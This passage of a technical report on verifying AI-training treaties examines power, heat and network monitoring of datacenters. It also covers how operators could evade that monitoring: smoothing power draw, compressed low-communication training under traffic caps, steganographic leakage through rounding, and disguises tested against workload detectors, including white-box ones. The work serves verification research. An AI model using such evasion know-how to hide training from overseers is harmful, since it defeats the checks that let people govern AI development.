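A verifier could measure a site's power at the point where it connects to the grid. Most transmission companies already use phasor measurement units, which estimate the size and timing of the 50 or 60 Hz wave in the power supply and usually report 30, 60 or 120 times a second. The international standard requires accuracy tests only for oscillations up to 2 Hz in one class of device and 5 Hz in the other. That range covers the cycle of training steps but not faster changes in power.

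In October 2024, PMU data from a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas misrepresented an oscillation above those limits. The data showed an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW, but a recorder that captured the electrical waveform itself showed about 23 Hz and 50 MW. The PMU reported 30 times a second, too slowly to follow 23 cycles a second, so the oscillation appeared at roughly the difference between the two rates. The PMU's internal filter, which isolates the main wave, also halved the oscillation's measured size.

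Chatterjee and colleagues reproduced the problem in the laboratory. A commercial PMU reported a 5 Hz oscillation at full size. At 27 Hz, even with 60 reports a second, it lost 72 percent of the oscillation in one setting and nearly all of it in the other. This loss matters most to a grid operator enforcing a limit in megawatts. A verifier mainly needs to know whether an oscillation exists, and Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* that common detection methods still work largely as well after the filtering.

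Recording the waveform directly avoids both errors but produces much more data. In *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee (2026) answered questions about this for the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), which promotes precise grid measurement. He recommended measuring at the grid connection and said that no sampling guideline for datacenters exists yet. The closest rule, for plants that connect through power electronics, is at least 64 samples per cycle of the main wave, or 3,840 a second on a 60 Hz grid. Participants added that very few recordings from real datacenters are public, which makes any detector hard to test.

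A verifier with a limited list of sites could manage the volume of data. In a trial by the utility Dominion Energy, 66 substations recorded 960 samples a second and produced 3.9 terabytes a day, which took hours to send to a central server. That is about 60 gigabytes a day per substation, and equipment at each substation could analyse the data and send only a summary.

Kimpson and colleagues look only for the training cycle, so their simulation uses just 20 readings a second. They model a site that either runs its declared inference or replaces it with training, using Ko and Zhu's figures for the training load. The training adds a peak to the power spectrum at the frequency of its steps, and the simulated inference has no such peak. However, the researchers had to devise the inference model themselves, and the power draw of a real service that starts requests in fixed batches can also rise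 and fall in a regular cycle. Real training steps also vary in length. Ko and Zhu assume a typical variation of 10 percent, which would spread the peak over a band of frequencies and make it harder to find.

*Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) describes a way to identify which facility caused a detected oscillation, using PMU readings from each facility's grid connection. But the cause may be something other than training. The Texas site was mining cryptocurrency, and badly adjusted power electronics have caused oscillations at ordinary datacenters.

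A verifier measuring power from outside the fence still depends on the host country. Power swings can travel a long way through a connected grid, but unlike seismic waves, which cross every border, they stop where the grid ends. To watch a site on a foreign grid, the verifier would need instruments at the site's grid connection or trustworthy data from the local grid company.

Grid meters could also help to find sites that an operator never declared. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes accounting for a country's electricity use to put an upper bound on the hidden training it could contain, but does not cover sites that generate their own power. In the run discussed earlier, of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, the chips alone would draw up to 70 MW for 29 days, which is a lot of unexplained demand. The method checks whether chips are missing from the declared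 list, so other inspections are needed to check what the declared chips are doing.

### Smoothing the swings to protect the grid

The regular power swings that would help a verifier are also a danger to the grid. Long transmission lines and power-station turbine shafts have natural frequencies, and swings that repeat at one of those frequencies can cause growing oscillations. In January 2019 an unstable power station in Florida set off a grid oscillation that stopped only when operators took the station out of service. Choukse and colleagues put the power swing driving that oscillation at about 200 MW and warn that the synchronized part of a large training load could be much greater.

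Grid companies have therefore begun to propose limits, which Chatterjee and colleagues list.

| Company | Proposed limit on a large load |
|---|---|
| American Transmission Company | Swings faster than 0.1 Hz no larger than 25 MW from peak to trough |
| ERCOT (Texas) | No repeated change of more than 10 MW within 5 seconds |
| Long Island Power Authority | About 10 MW at 1 to 5 Hz, and 3.5 MW at 5 to 55 Hz |
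| Alberta Electric System Operator | Changes below 16 kilowatts in any 100 milliseconds |

The limits would affect large runs first. If the chips' power falls by 30 to 80 percent during each exchange, a run on 100,000 H100s swings by 21 to 56 MW and breaks the Texas limit, while a run on 10,000 swings by 2 to 6 MW and stays within it. The smaller run could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month, so an operator in Texas could cross the lower of the proposed treaty thresholds without smoothing its power draw. In Alberta, even the smaller run would need smoothing.

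Operators can smooth the load in three places, one of which is software. It can give waiting chips filler work, such as pointless matrix multiplications. Choukse and colleagues built such a system, Firefly, which slowed training by less than 5 percent. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar system on a region-scale training cluster, which a user turns on with a single setting. Oracle, a large cloud company, is working on the same problem (*A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*).

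The chip can also smooth its own power draw. NVIDIA's GB200 has a setting that keeps its power at or above a chosen floor, which can be up to 90 percent of its rating. In a simulation based on the recorded training run, a 90 percent floor increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Batteries or other storage waste less energy, because they charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10-kilowatt unit that works with any training software, using $3,500 of parts. At that price, the parts for 100 MW would cost $35 million, far less than the chips.

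The amount of signal that remains depends on the method. The last column below shows how much of the 28 MW swing from 50,000 H100s would remain if each method performed as reported on chips of the same rating.

| Method | Reported result | Swing left |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work (Firefly) | Holds power at up to 100% of the rating | Little or none |
| Power floor in the chip (GB200) | Holds power at 90% of the rating, with brief peaks of 110% | About 7 MW |
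| Large battery system | 70% less variation | About 8 MW |
| Rack storage (*EasyRider*) | Spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more | About 0.3 MW |

The 70 percent figure comes from one battery maker's installation, cited in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026). The last row assumes that the storage averages the load over 30 seconds, which shrinks a one-second cycle to about 1 percent of its size. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining chip or software smoothing with rack storage, so a site that followed their advice would probably have smaller load swings than one with a chip floor alone.

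A swing of seven or eight megawatts should still be visible. If a hundred independent rows of inference servers each varied by 9 percent, the square-root rule implies that their total would vary by about 0.9 percent, or 0.9 MW at a 100 MW site. A swing of 0.3 MW would be smaller than that, so the verifier would have to find it by its regularity over a long recording.

Smoothing also gives an evader an excuse, because a datacenter that hides its power swings may only be following the grid company's rules. A state that muffles a nuclear explosion in a large cavity has no such innocent reason for digging it. Smoothing equipment isn't suspicious in itself, since inference sites also have a reason to buy it. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a load swinging once a second between 5 kilowatts and 510 watts wastes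 1.66 percent more power than a steady load with the same average.

Batteries leave the chips' power draw unchanged, so a meter between the battery and the chips would still record the swing. So would the clamp sensors on each card's supply cable and the battery's record of charging and discharging. All of these require access to the site, which a grid meter was meant to avoid. Filler work and power floors change the chips' draw itself, so moving the meter doesn't undo their effect.

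Training could also become less synchronized. Choukse and colleagues urge developers to overlap computing with communication and to stagger the work across chips, which would shrink the power swings at their source. Scher and Thiergart expect that an operator trying to hide a run could use such methods with only a small loss of speed.

### What heat can add

Nearly all the electricity that enters a datacenter leaves as heat, so its waste heat gives a rough measure of its power use. But waste heat shows little of the work's rhythm, because chips, cooling water and buildings take time to warm up and cool down. If a cooling system takes five minutes to respond to a change in load, it reduces the temperature swing from a one-second cycle by a factor of almost 2,000. A chip's own temperature sensor responds faster, but it still lags behind the chip's power reading.

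No study appears to have separated training from inference by heat, and there is little physical reason to expect that it can be done. The daily cycle is slow enough to show up in temperature, but it is a weak clue even when power is measured directly.

Thermal satellites are more useful for finding sites and judging how busy they are than for measuring their power use. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), the commercial satellite HotSat-2 takes images by day and night at 3.5 metres per pixel. That is fine enough to show which parts of a large building are warm. A series of images could show whether a supposedly idle site was running, or whether a new hall had come into use. Estimating power use from the images would be harder, because the temperature of a roof or cooling unit also depends on the weather and the type of cooling.

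An operator could make even satellite heat detection difficult by putting the chips under the sea. Older satellites tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant generates about 5,900 MW and releases its water at a single point on the surface. An underwater cluster big enough to train a frontier model would draw about 150 to 200 MW and release its heat at depth, so the warm water would mix with colder water as it rose. HotSat-2 doesn't record the pair of longer infrared wavelengths needed to measure the sea's absolute temperature. The satellites that record them produce much coarser images, and the operator could weaken the signal further by sinking the chips deeper or spreading them out.

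## Traffic between chips and out of the building

Batteries can flatten a site's power draw, but the chips in a training run must still exchange data at every step. A verifier could measure that exchange on the cables between machines. It could also record all data entering and leaving the building, and later ask the operator to account for it.

### Gradients, activations and tokens

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so operators spread each copy over dozens or hundreds. Those chips send one another activations, the intermediate results that pass from one part of the model to the next. This happens in both training and inference, so traffic among a copy's chips is weak evidence of which one is running.

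Traffic between copies of the model is a stronger signal. During training, the copies average their gradients at every step, which sends a burst of data about as big as the model across the network. Copies doing inference send out little more than their answers.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project that Aaron Scher supervised for MIRI, estimates the gap between training and serving traffic for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights. Stored as 16-bit numbers, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. In training, each copy of the model sends and receives that much at every step, so with 10-second steps it moves about 268 gigabytes a second. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model might generate 10,000 tokens per chip per second. At two bytes a token, that is 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

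Real services send far more per token than the token itself. OpenAI's streaming format wraps each one in a label with the model's name, a timestamp and other details, which comes to about 250 bytes according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. From DeepSeek's published throughput, Cankaya estimates that 256 chips would send out 96 megabytes a second. At that rate, a 72-chip rack would send 27 megabytes a second, about 10,000 times less than in training. Even so, a tight cap on traffic would force operators to add the wrapping somewhere else.

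Both kinds of work also involve occasional large transfers. An operator has to load a model's weights before serving it, and a training run regularly saves its weights to storage.

### Islands with capped connections

An interconnect limit would use this gap to prevent large training runs instead of just detecting them. Gabriel Kulp and others introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set, and Scher and Thiergart calculated tentative limits the same year. A treaty would divide a datacenter's chips into islands, each big enough to serve a model. The links inside an island would stay fast, but the links between islands would be very slow. Inference could continue much as before. Training a model with a trillion weights would require each island to send 2 terabytes at every step, which takes more than two days at 10 megabytes a second.

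An operator could train at full speed within an island, so the size of the islands determines how big a run could escape the limit. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 72 chips need 11 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 256 chips need about three. Newer chips are faster and shorten these times in proportion. Some designs also connect many more chips directly. Cankaya notes that a pod of Google's TPUs can exceed 9,000 chips. At H100 speed, 9,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. For such hardware, the verifier would have to split up the pod.

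### MIRI's experiments

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on four A100 chips in two rented servers, joined by a 12.5-gigabyte-per-second Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds. They fine-tuned two language models across both servers, and separately ran text, image and video generation.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
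| Training that synchronizes every 500 steps | None, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of 700 kilobytes a second |

The second row shows an attempt at evasion using DiLoCo, in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the servers average their changes. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the spikes still stood out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose an alarm at 1 megabyte per second, with a backup alarm at 2 gigabytes in any hour. They also found that a hard cap of 1 megabyte per second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

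The test was easy in some ways. The 70-billion-weight model used for text generation ran entirely on one server, so the activations passing between its parts never crossed the measured link. The image generator came close to the alarm level at only one request every two seconds. The two researchers estimate that a modern rack serving DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 megabytes a second, which is above the cap they tested. A limit for current hardware would probably have to be closer to 10 megabytes a second.

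They also list several downsides of their own design:

- The monitoring program runs on the operator's machines, so the operator can easily falsify its reports. It also samples too slowly to catch every short burst, although the hourly total would still count them.
- Loading a model exceeds the limit. At 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to arrive. A treaty could permit rare bursts, or have a server that the verifier trusts check the weights before passing them on.
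- The limit may not stop reinforcement learning or LoRA, which need less communication than ordinary pretraining.
- An operator might find a channel that the limiter doesn't cover, such as a physical side channel.

One estimate is that an engineering team could install a software traffic limiter in a couple of person-weeks. The limiter reveals only how much data moves, and the operator can encrypt the data. A limiter built into hardware would be harder to cheat, because the verifier would no longer depend on the operator's software.

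### Chattier inference and quieter training

Changes in how companies serve models have increased inference traffic. DeepSeek's large models are mixtures of experts, the sub-networks mentioned earlier. DeepSeek spread each copy that generates text over 18 servers, or 144 chips, and these must send each token's activations to the chips that hold the chosen experts. An island of 72 such chips would be too small for that arrangement. The traffic also depends on what users write. In one layer of a small model with 64 experts, a narrow text used 28 of them and a varied text used 52, according to *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026).

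DeepSeek also processes prompts and generates answers on separate chips. While reading a prompt, the model saves intermediate results for each token, known as the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word. The generating chips need this cache, which in DeepSeek's design holds 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token. A prompt server handles 73,700 tokens a second, so it may send about 5 gigabytes a second. The six prompt servers in Cankaya's 256-chip example would together send about 31 gigabytes a second. One training copy of the same model sends only about four times as much in gradients, if a step takes 10 seconds.

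A verifier who measured traffic between these servers could therefore easily mistake inference for training. Putting the prompt chips and the generating chips on the same island would fix this. MIRI expects that an island of a few hundred chips would be enough to contain both the cache transfers and the traffic among the chips running a copy of the model. But islands that big also allow more training, and they are likely to grow as models do.

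Meanwhile, developers are finding ways to train with less communication. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet by separate groups of chips. Each group trained alone for 30 steps, then shared only the largest changes from every block of 4,096 weights, rounded to a few bits, and carried the rest over to the next exchange. This compression made each update about 2 gigabytes, 146 times smaller than it would be as 32-bit numbers. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method, puts the computing time between exchanges at around four and a half minutes. On average, then, a group sent about 7 megabytes a second, which a cap of 10 megabytes a second would allow.

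Training Covenant-72B took less than a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, so it doesn't show that the method works for a banned run. The table estimates how much a cap would slow the training of a model with a trillion weights if the method did work. The estimates assume steps of 10 seconds and count only the time an island spends computing and sending.

| Training method | Slowdown at 10 megabytes a second | Slowdown at 1 megabyte a second |
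|---|---|---|
| Full gradients at every step | 20,000 times | 200,000 times |
| Uncompressed exchange every 500 steps | 41 times | 401 times |
| Compressed exchange every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B | 10 times | 92 times |
| Compressed exchange every 500 steps | 1.5 times | 6.5 times |

A tenfold slowdown would stretch the 29-day run at 10^26 FLOP to nearly ten months, which a government willing to wait might accept. The last row is the most worrying, but it is hypothetical. Copies that train alone for longer drift further apart, so the model may learn less from each step. The table leaves out incoming traffic. Each island has to receive the other islands' changes, and if a thousand islands each picked different weights to share, the combined update would be much larger. A cap in both directions would therefore slow the run more than the table shows.

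The compressed method would also shrink an update to the 8-billion-weight model in MIRI's test to about 0.2 gigabytes, so an operator could send one every hour without reaching either alarm level. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only a basic, uncompressed version of DiLoCo and call for further attempts to break the limit.

Wiping the chips' memory could make the cap more effective. The verifier would fill the memory with random data, as in Monfared and colleagues' test, and let the operator reload only approved weights. If this happened daily, an island capped at 10 megabytes a second could save at most 864 gigabytes of progress before each wipe, less than a tenth of the roughly 10 terabytes that a trillion-weight training run needs to hold its weights and the optimizer's running averages. MIRI estimates that filling a pod's fast memory takes tens of minutes and filling its solid-state drives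 takes hours, so the wipes would take up some working time.

Reinforcement learning offers another way around the cap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer who uses 95 percent of its compute to generate attempts on monitored chips and the other 5 percent to calculate weight updates at hidden sites. The monitored chips would do only inference, but they would still need the improved weights, and sending a terabyte to an island of these chips at 10 megabytes a second takes 28 hours. The developer could shorten the wait by sending only small LoRA updates.

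Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes size-limited pods with throttled external links. It accepts that a cap won't make training impossible, but the design is intended to make it uneconomic to train a model at least ten times the size of today's largest. Lucid presents this as a first step toward recording the traffic and recomputing it.

### Tapping the cables

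A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, a tap can be as simple as two strands of glass fused so that some of the light passes from one into the other. Stock exchanges already use taps with precise clocks to keep evidence for regulators.

Taps are cheapest at the edge of the building. Cankaya estimates the outgoing traffic of a 200,000-chip datacenter at about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, the recording equipment would cost about $885,000, or around 0.01 percent of the cost of a site that size. Taps on the links between groups of chips would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the datacenter's cost and could probably record only random samples, because those links carry so much more traffic. Inside a rack, the chips often communicate over copper, which can't be split passively, so a tap there would need help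 from the company that makes the switches or signal boosters.

The recorded traffic contains customers' conversations and the operator's secrets, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the verifier only hashes of it. A hash identifies a piece of data almost uniquely but can't be reversed to recover it. The operator keeps the original data and must produce it on request.

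The tap also removes places where the operator could hide messages. Either end can choose the values of some packet fields, such as port numbers, and the timing of packets can also carry information. The tap overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The operator and the verifier generate the random numbers jointly, so neither can use them to send a message. Each side can also watch the tap's output through a splitter, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other.

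An audit would then go roughly as follows. The steps combine this design with MIRI's.

1. As traffic crosses the boundary, the tap hashes groups of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives a copy, recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
2. At any later date, the verifier picks some of the hashes, either at random or from a suspicious period.
3. The operator feeds the matching traffic into isolated computers inside its own building, along with the model and the settings it says it used.
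4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the model again on the same prompts, and compare the results with the recorded answers.
5. They release only a verdict. MIRI suggests at least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, which must agree before anything leaves.

Random sampling reduces the number of hashes that need checking. If one in a thousand hashes covered traffic that the operator couldn't explain, 3,000 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

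Storage is affordable too. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second and send every token in its own 200-byte message. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, or under 1 percent of the site's cost. More compact formats could cut the storage by orders of magnitude. The verifier shouldn't hash single tokens, because it could then hash every token in the model's vocabulary and look up the matches to read the answers. Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least 10 tokens per message, or about 100 messages per hash.

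### What recomputation can settle

Traffic volume is probabilistic evidence of training. An island that sends 200 megabytes a second in a short burst every few hours may be training, but it may also be moving cached prompts or loading a model. The burst is stronger evidence of training at a site where these innocent explanations are rare, but the verifier may not know how common they are there.

Checking the transferred data can settle an individual case, as an on-site inspection is meant to do under the test-ban treaty. Suppose an island triggers an alarm by receiving a terabyte overnight. The verifier asks the operator for data that matches the hashes from that night. If the operator produces an approved model's weights and they account for every byte, the verifier can drop the matter. If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the check, whatever it was doing.

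A mismatch in the recomputed answers is less conclusive. The operator may have lied about the model or its settings, but faulty equipment could also cause a mismatch. MIRI's proposal calls for tests that establish how often honest sites produce mismatches, and for an agreed series of further disclosures to find the cause. Even a deliberate mismatch proves only that the operator ran something other than what it declared. To confirm training, the auditors would need the data itself, such as gradients that a tap between islands had sampled and stored. They could then rerun the suspected training step and check whether the results match.

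Rounding makes all of this harder. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying order, and the order slightly changes the rounding, so a rerun can give a slightly different answer even if the operator is honest. If the auditors tolerate such differences, the operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte model in under three days.

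The leak would matter much less to an operator trying to train across islands. At the same rates, a 72-chip island could hide about 1.8 kilobytes a second in its outgoing tokens. At that speed, sending one compressed update to a trillion-weight model, about 27 gigabytes, would take nearly six months. Taps at the edge of every island, backed by recomputation, would be thousands of times stricter than a 10-megabyte cap for outgoing data. Cankaya and colleagues don't limit hidden messages entering an island, because users' prompts can contain anything.

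Reproducing outputs exactly would close most of the leak. DeepSeek has released software that makes its model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* replaces rounded numbers with integers, so the output is identical whichever machine runs which layer, and a single hash can check it.

Taps only at the edge of the building stop the results of hidden work from leaving but, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, don't directly prevent the work. An operator could train a model and use it inside the building. The verifier could work out how much chip time was left after producing the verified answers, but an operator could understate how fast its chips work. DeepSeek's servers generate 14,800 tokens a second. If an operator with the same servers declared a maximum of 10,000, about a third of its chip time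 would be free for something else.

Nor can an audit reveal whether somebody will later train a model on the text that an approved model generates.

### What exists and what doesn't

Two companies have built prototypes with physical taps: Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design, an engineering firm, in 2026. Amodo has also built a device that uses network processors to limit the bandwidth of a single tray of chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* cites both companies' work as evidence that the basic hardware is feasible.

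Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports how fast ordinary equipment can hash traffic on a 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 gigabytes a second. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were 512 bytes or shorter. An NVIDIA network processor, which would have been cheaper and smaller, reached only about 162 gigabits a second because every packet had to cross its memory twice. Putting a full server on each link is plausible at the edge of a building but not inside a datacenter with more than 10,000 links. Amodo concludes that some verification plans will need specialised chips, but it hasn't yet built a version that uses them.

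The fastest methods in these tests are also poorly suited to the audit. They require a secret key to compute each hash, and someone who has the key may be able to construct two packets with the same hash. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator recomputes every hash, so it would need the key. The verifier could get around this by revealing each key only after the traffic had passed. BLAKE3, which needs no secret key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

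Cankaya and colleagues' complete device exists only as a design and a slow software simulation. They expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from packets at 100 gigabits a second, but one side controlled it. Nobody has tested the version that two rivals could share.

Amodo's review, as reported in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, found good progress on the algorithms, but rated three other areas as not on track: the security of the recomputation servers, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical audits. Nobody had begun organised attempts to break the recomputation scheme. *Fides*, an open-source project, has since built a software testbed for an inference-only tap. It can test the protocol but not the fibres, seals and guards that a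 real tap would depend on.

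## Training disguised as permitted work

Most of the results so far concern training that nobody tried to hide. A government or company that breaks a treaty will try to hide it, so Rahman and Tajdari, and separately Gargiulo and Kulp, also disguised real training jobs. Each team measured how often its detector still caught the disguised jobs and retrained the detector on recordings of them.

Some of their disguises slow the work or leave the chip idle for part of the time, so that it looks less busy than it usually is in training. Others mix training with inference, so that permitted work fills most of a recording. Some imitate a different program, such as a scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. Others use unusually little memory or spread the job over several chips so that none stands out.

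### Five rounds against the chip counters

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises to exploit the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector on the new examples. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. The fifth round was a white-box test, in which the evader knew how the detector worked internally.

An evader may use a disguise the verifier hasn't thought of. To imitate this, the researchers trained the detector on ordinary work and all but one of the disguises, then tested it on the one they had left out. Each range below runs from the disguise the detector caught least often to the one it caught most often.

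| Round | Disguises | Caught by a detector trained on no disguises | Caught by a detector trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining earlier disguises | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
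| 5 | White-box | Not tested | 43–87% |

A detector trained only on ordinary work is not good enough, since it missed one of the round 2 disguises every time. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, in all five rounds. But a verifier only has examples of the disguises it has invented or discovered, so the last column is the better guide.

The detector caught 95.2 percent of unseen disguises, averaged over the 18 families that needed no inside knowledge. Adding the two white-box families, which did need it, lowers the average to 92.2 percent. Both averages count every family equally, whereas a real evader would look for the disguise most likely to get through. The detector caught five of the 20 families less than 90 percent of the time. Among the families that needed no inside knowledge, the hardest to catch kept the chip's load low and got through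 about 40 percent of the time.

The white-box detection range of 43 to 87 percent comes from just two families. The detector caught the one that disguised full training 87 percent of the time and the one that disguised LoRA 43 percent of the time. Before retraining, the round 4 detector had missed up to 94 percent of some white-box disguises.

The detector did best on training that used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6 percent of it in each of four families, on machines with up to eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage in the case that matters most, because chips that train together have to exchange data. They say the detector learned to recognise this exchange, but none of its nine counters measures it, so the detector must have learned to recognise a side effect, perhaps the drop in power and utilization while chips wait for one another.

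That matters when extending the result to large clusters. Chips that compute while exchanging data, or exchange it less often, would pause less, and developers already want both for speed. The researchers didn't test training across many machines. They also built all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and didn't test any written in custom low-level code for the chip.

Some disguises could be detected from power use outside the chip. On a desktop computer connected to a plug meter, ordinary AI and scientific work drew 68 to 80 watts more at the wall than the chip reported. Four kinds of disguise kept the computer's main processor so busy that the gap rose to 180 to 230 watts. The chip's counters don't measure this extra power, so a verifier who also reads a power meter would be harder to fool. The gap might be less obvious in a server, where one host computer serves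 eight chips that draw far more power.

### Four disguises against the current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp tested fewer disguises but recorded each one on all seventeen of their language models, making 680 recordings in total. They also measured how much each disguise slowed training compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. A disguise that cuts training speed by a fraction L makes a run take 1/(1 − L) times as long. The last column applies this to a 10^26 FLOP run, which would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s without a disguise.

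| Disguise | Caught, trained on no disguises | Caught, trained on the other three | Loss of speed | Length of a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% | 40–66 days |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% | 48–50 days |
| Mixing full training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% | 56–66 days |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% | 44–94 days |

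The detection ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals across the seventeen models, and the speed-loss ranges run from the lowest to the highest loss among four models.

The first row is encouraging for the verifier. The disguise there targeted the optimizer update, the detector's best clue, yet even a detector trained without any disguised examples caught every recording.

Mixed LoRA was much harder to catch, because its updates take up only about 1 percent of a recording and barely change the averages that the detector uses. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the brief quiet dip of an update anywhere in the recording. This raised detection to 98 to 100 percent. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they instead set it on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false alarm rate,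 by about 2.5 percentage points for the detector trained on the other three disguises. False alarms were worse in Kimpson's replication, where retraining on disguised jobs made the detector flag all of the lawful prompt-reading.

The retrained detector did better on an unfamiliar model than on an unfamiliar disguise. When it was trained on all four disguises but not on the model, it detected mixed LoRA 86 to 100 percent of the time, even without the extra rule. Both studies therefore suggest that a verifier should focus on inventing disguises before an evader does.

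Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their fast probe makes disguise substantially harder than the chip's counters do. They compare their results with a study of the counters, whose average accuracy on unseen disguises, including white-box ones, they give as 98.2 percent. The correct average is 92.2 percent, and the higher figure is the pooled accuracy from a test in which the detector had already seen the disguises. The correction favours their argument, but the comparison is still uneven because they tried four disguises and the other study tried 20. Even their hardest case didn't include an evader who could practise against the detector. They also used a single chip, and they say their tests aren't a comprehensive evaluation.

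### What a disguise costs

An evader who didn't want to wait could add chips instead, but finishing in 29 days with these losses would take between 139,000 and 326,000 H100s rather than 100,000. Decoy inference also uses electricity, so the chips' consumption could rise from 49 gigawatt-hours to as much as 160.

The upper end of these ranges comes from mixed LoRA, which isn't a real substitute for a banned pretraining run. LoRA can change an existing model only in limited ways, so a token of LoRA training is worth less than a token of full training. Disguising full training lengthens the 29-day run to 40 to 66 days. LoRA matters more for the later stages of training, which a treaty might also cover.

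The slowdown also depends on the model. Mixed LoRA cut training speed by 69 percent on a model with 4 billion weights but by only 34 percent on one with 21 billion, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Tests of four models on one chip are too few to predict the slowdown for a much larger model on a cluster.

Rahman and Tajdari say disguising training is economically unviable at frontier scale, but they don't report how much their disguises slowed it. Some must have slowed it a great deal. The most extreme left the chip idle 95 percent of the time, which would stretch a 29-day run to about 580 days. The detector still caught disguises in that family 97.6 percent of the time on average, even when they were new to it.

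### Would the evader know the detector?

Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box round "a disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency, stealing the detector and making the training as hard as possible for that detector to identify. On this view, a verifier can mostly rely on the better figures from the earlier rounds, as long as it keeps its detector secret.

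The opposing view is that a treaty's detector can't be secret. Two states that distrust each other would both want to inspect the program used to decide whether they have broken the agreement, in case it has errors or a hidden bias. Each would therefore receive the detector as a condition of signing, without any spying. White-box evasion would then be the normal case, and 43 to 87 percent would be the figures to plan with.

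For a treaty between states, the second view seems right. Secrecy is more realistic for a cloud company that watches its customers, because it can keep its detector private and change it at any time. Seismologists work with public methods, and any government can calculate where a planned nuclear test would fall relative to the screening line used in Vienna. But a developer could spend months testing disguises against a copy of the detector on its own chips, while a government can't rehearse a nuclear test unobserved.

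One suggested response is to publish the methods but keep the measurement schedule secret. The verifier would keep randomly changing which chips it measures and when. An operator who didn't know the schedule would have to disguise every chip all the time and bear the full loss of speed. Secrecy would also defeat any disguise that depends on knowing when a measurement begins and ends. It wouldn't help against a disguise that works at every moment, so the detector itself still has to be good.

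Nobody knows yet how good the detector can get. After retraining, it resisted white-box disguises better than before, which suggests that each round of retraining helps. But Rahman and Tajdari ran only one round, and say more are needed to learn whether an evader with inside knowledge can always avoid detection.

### Would a slowdown deter a state?

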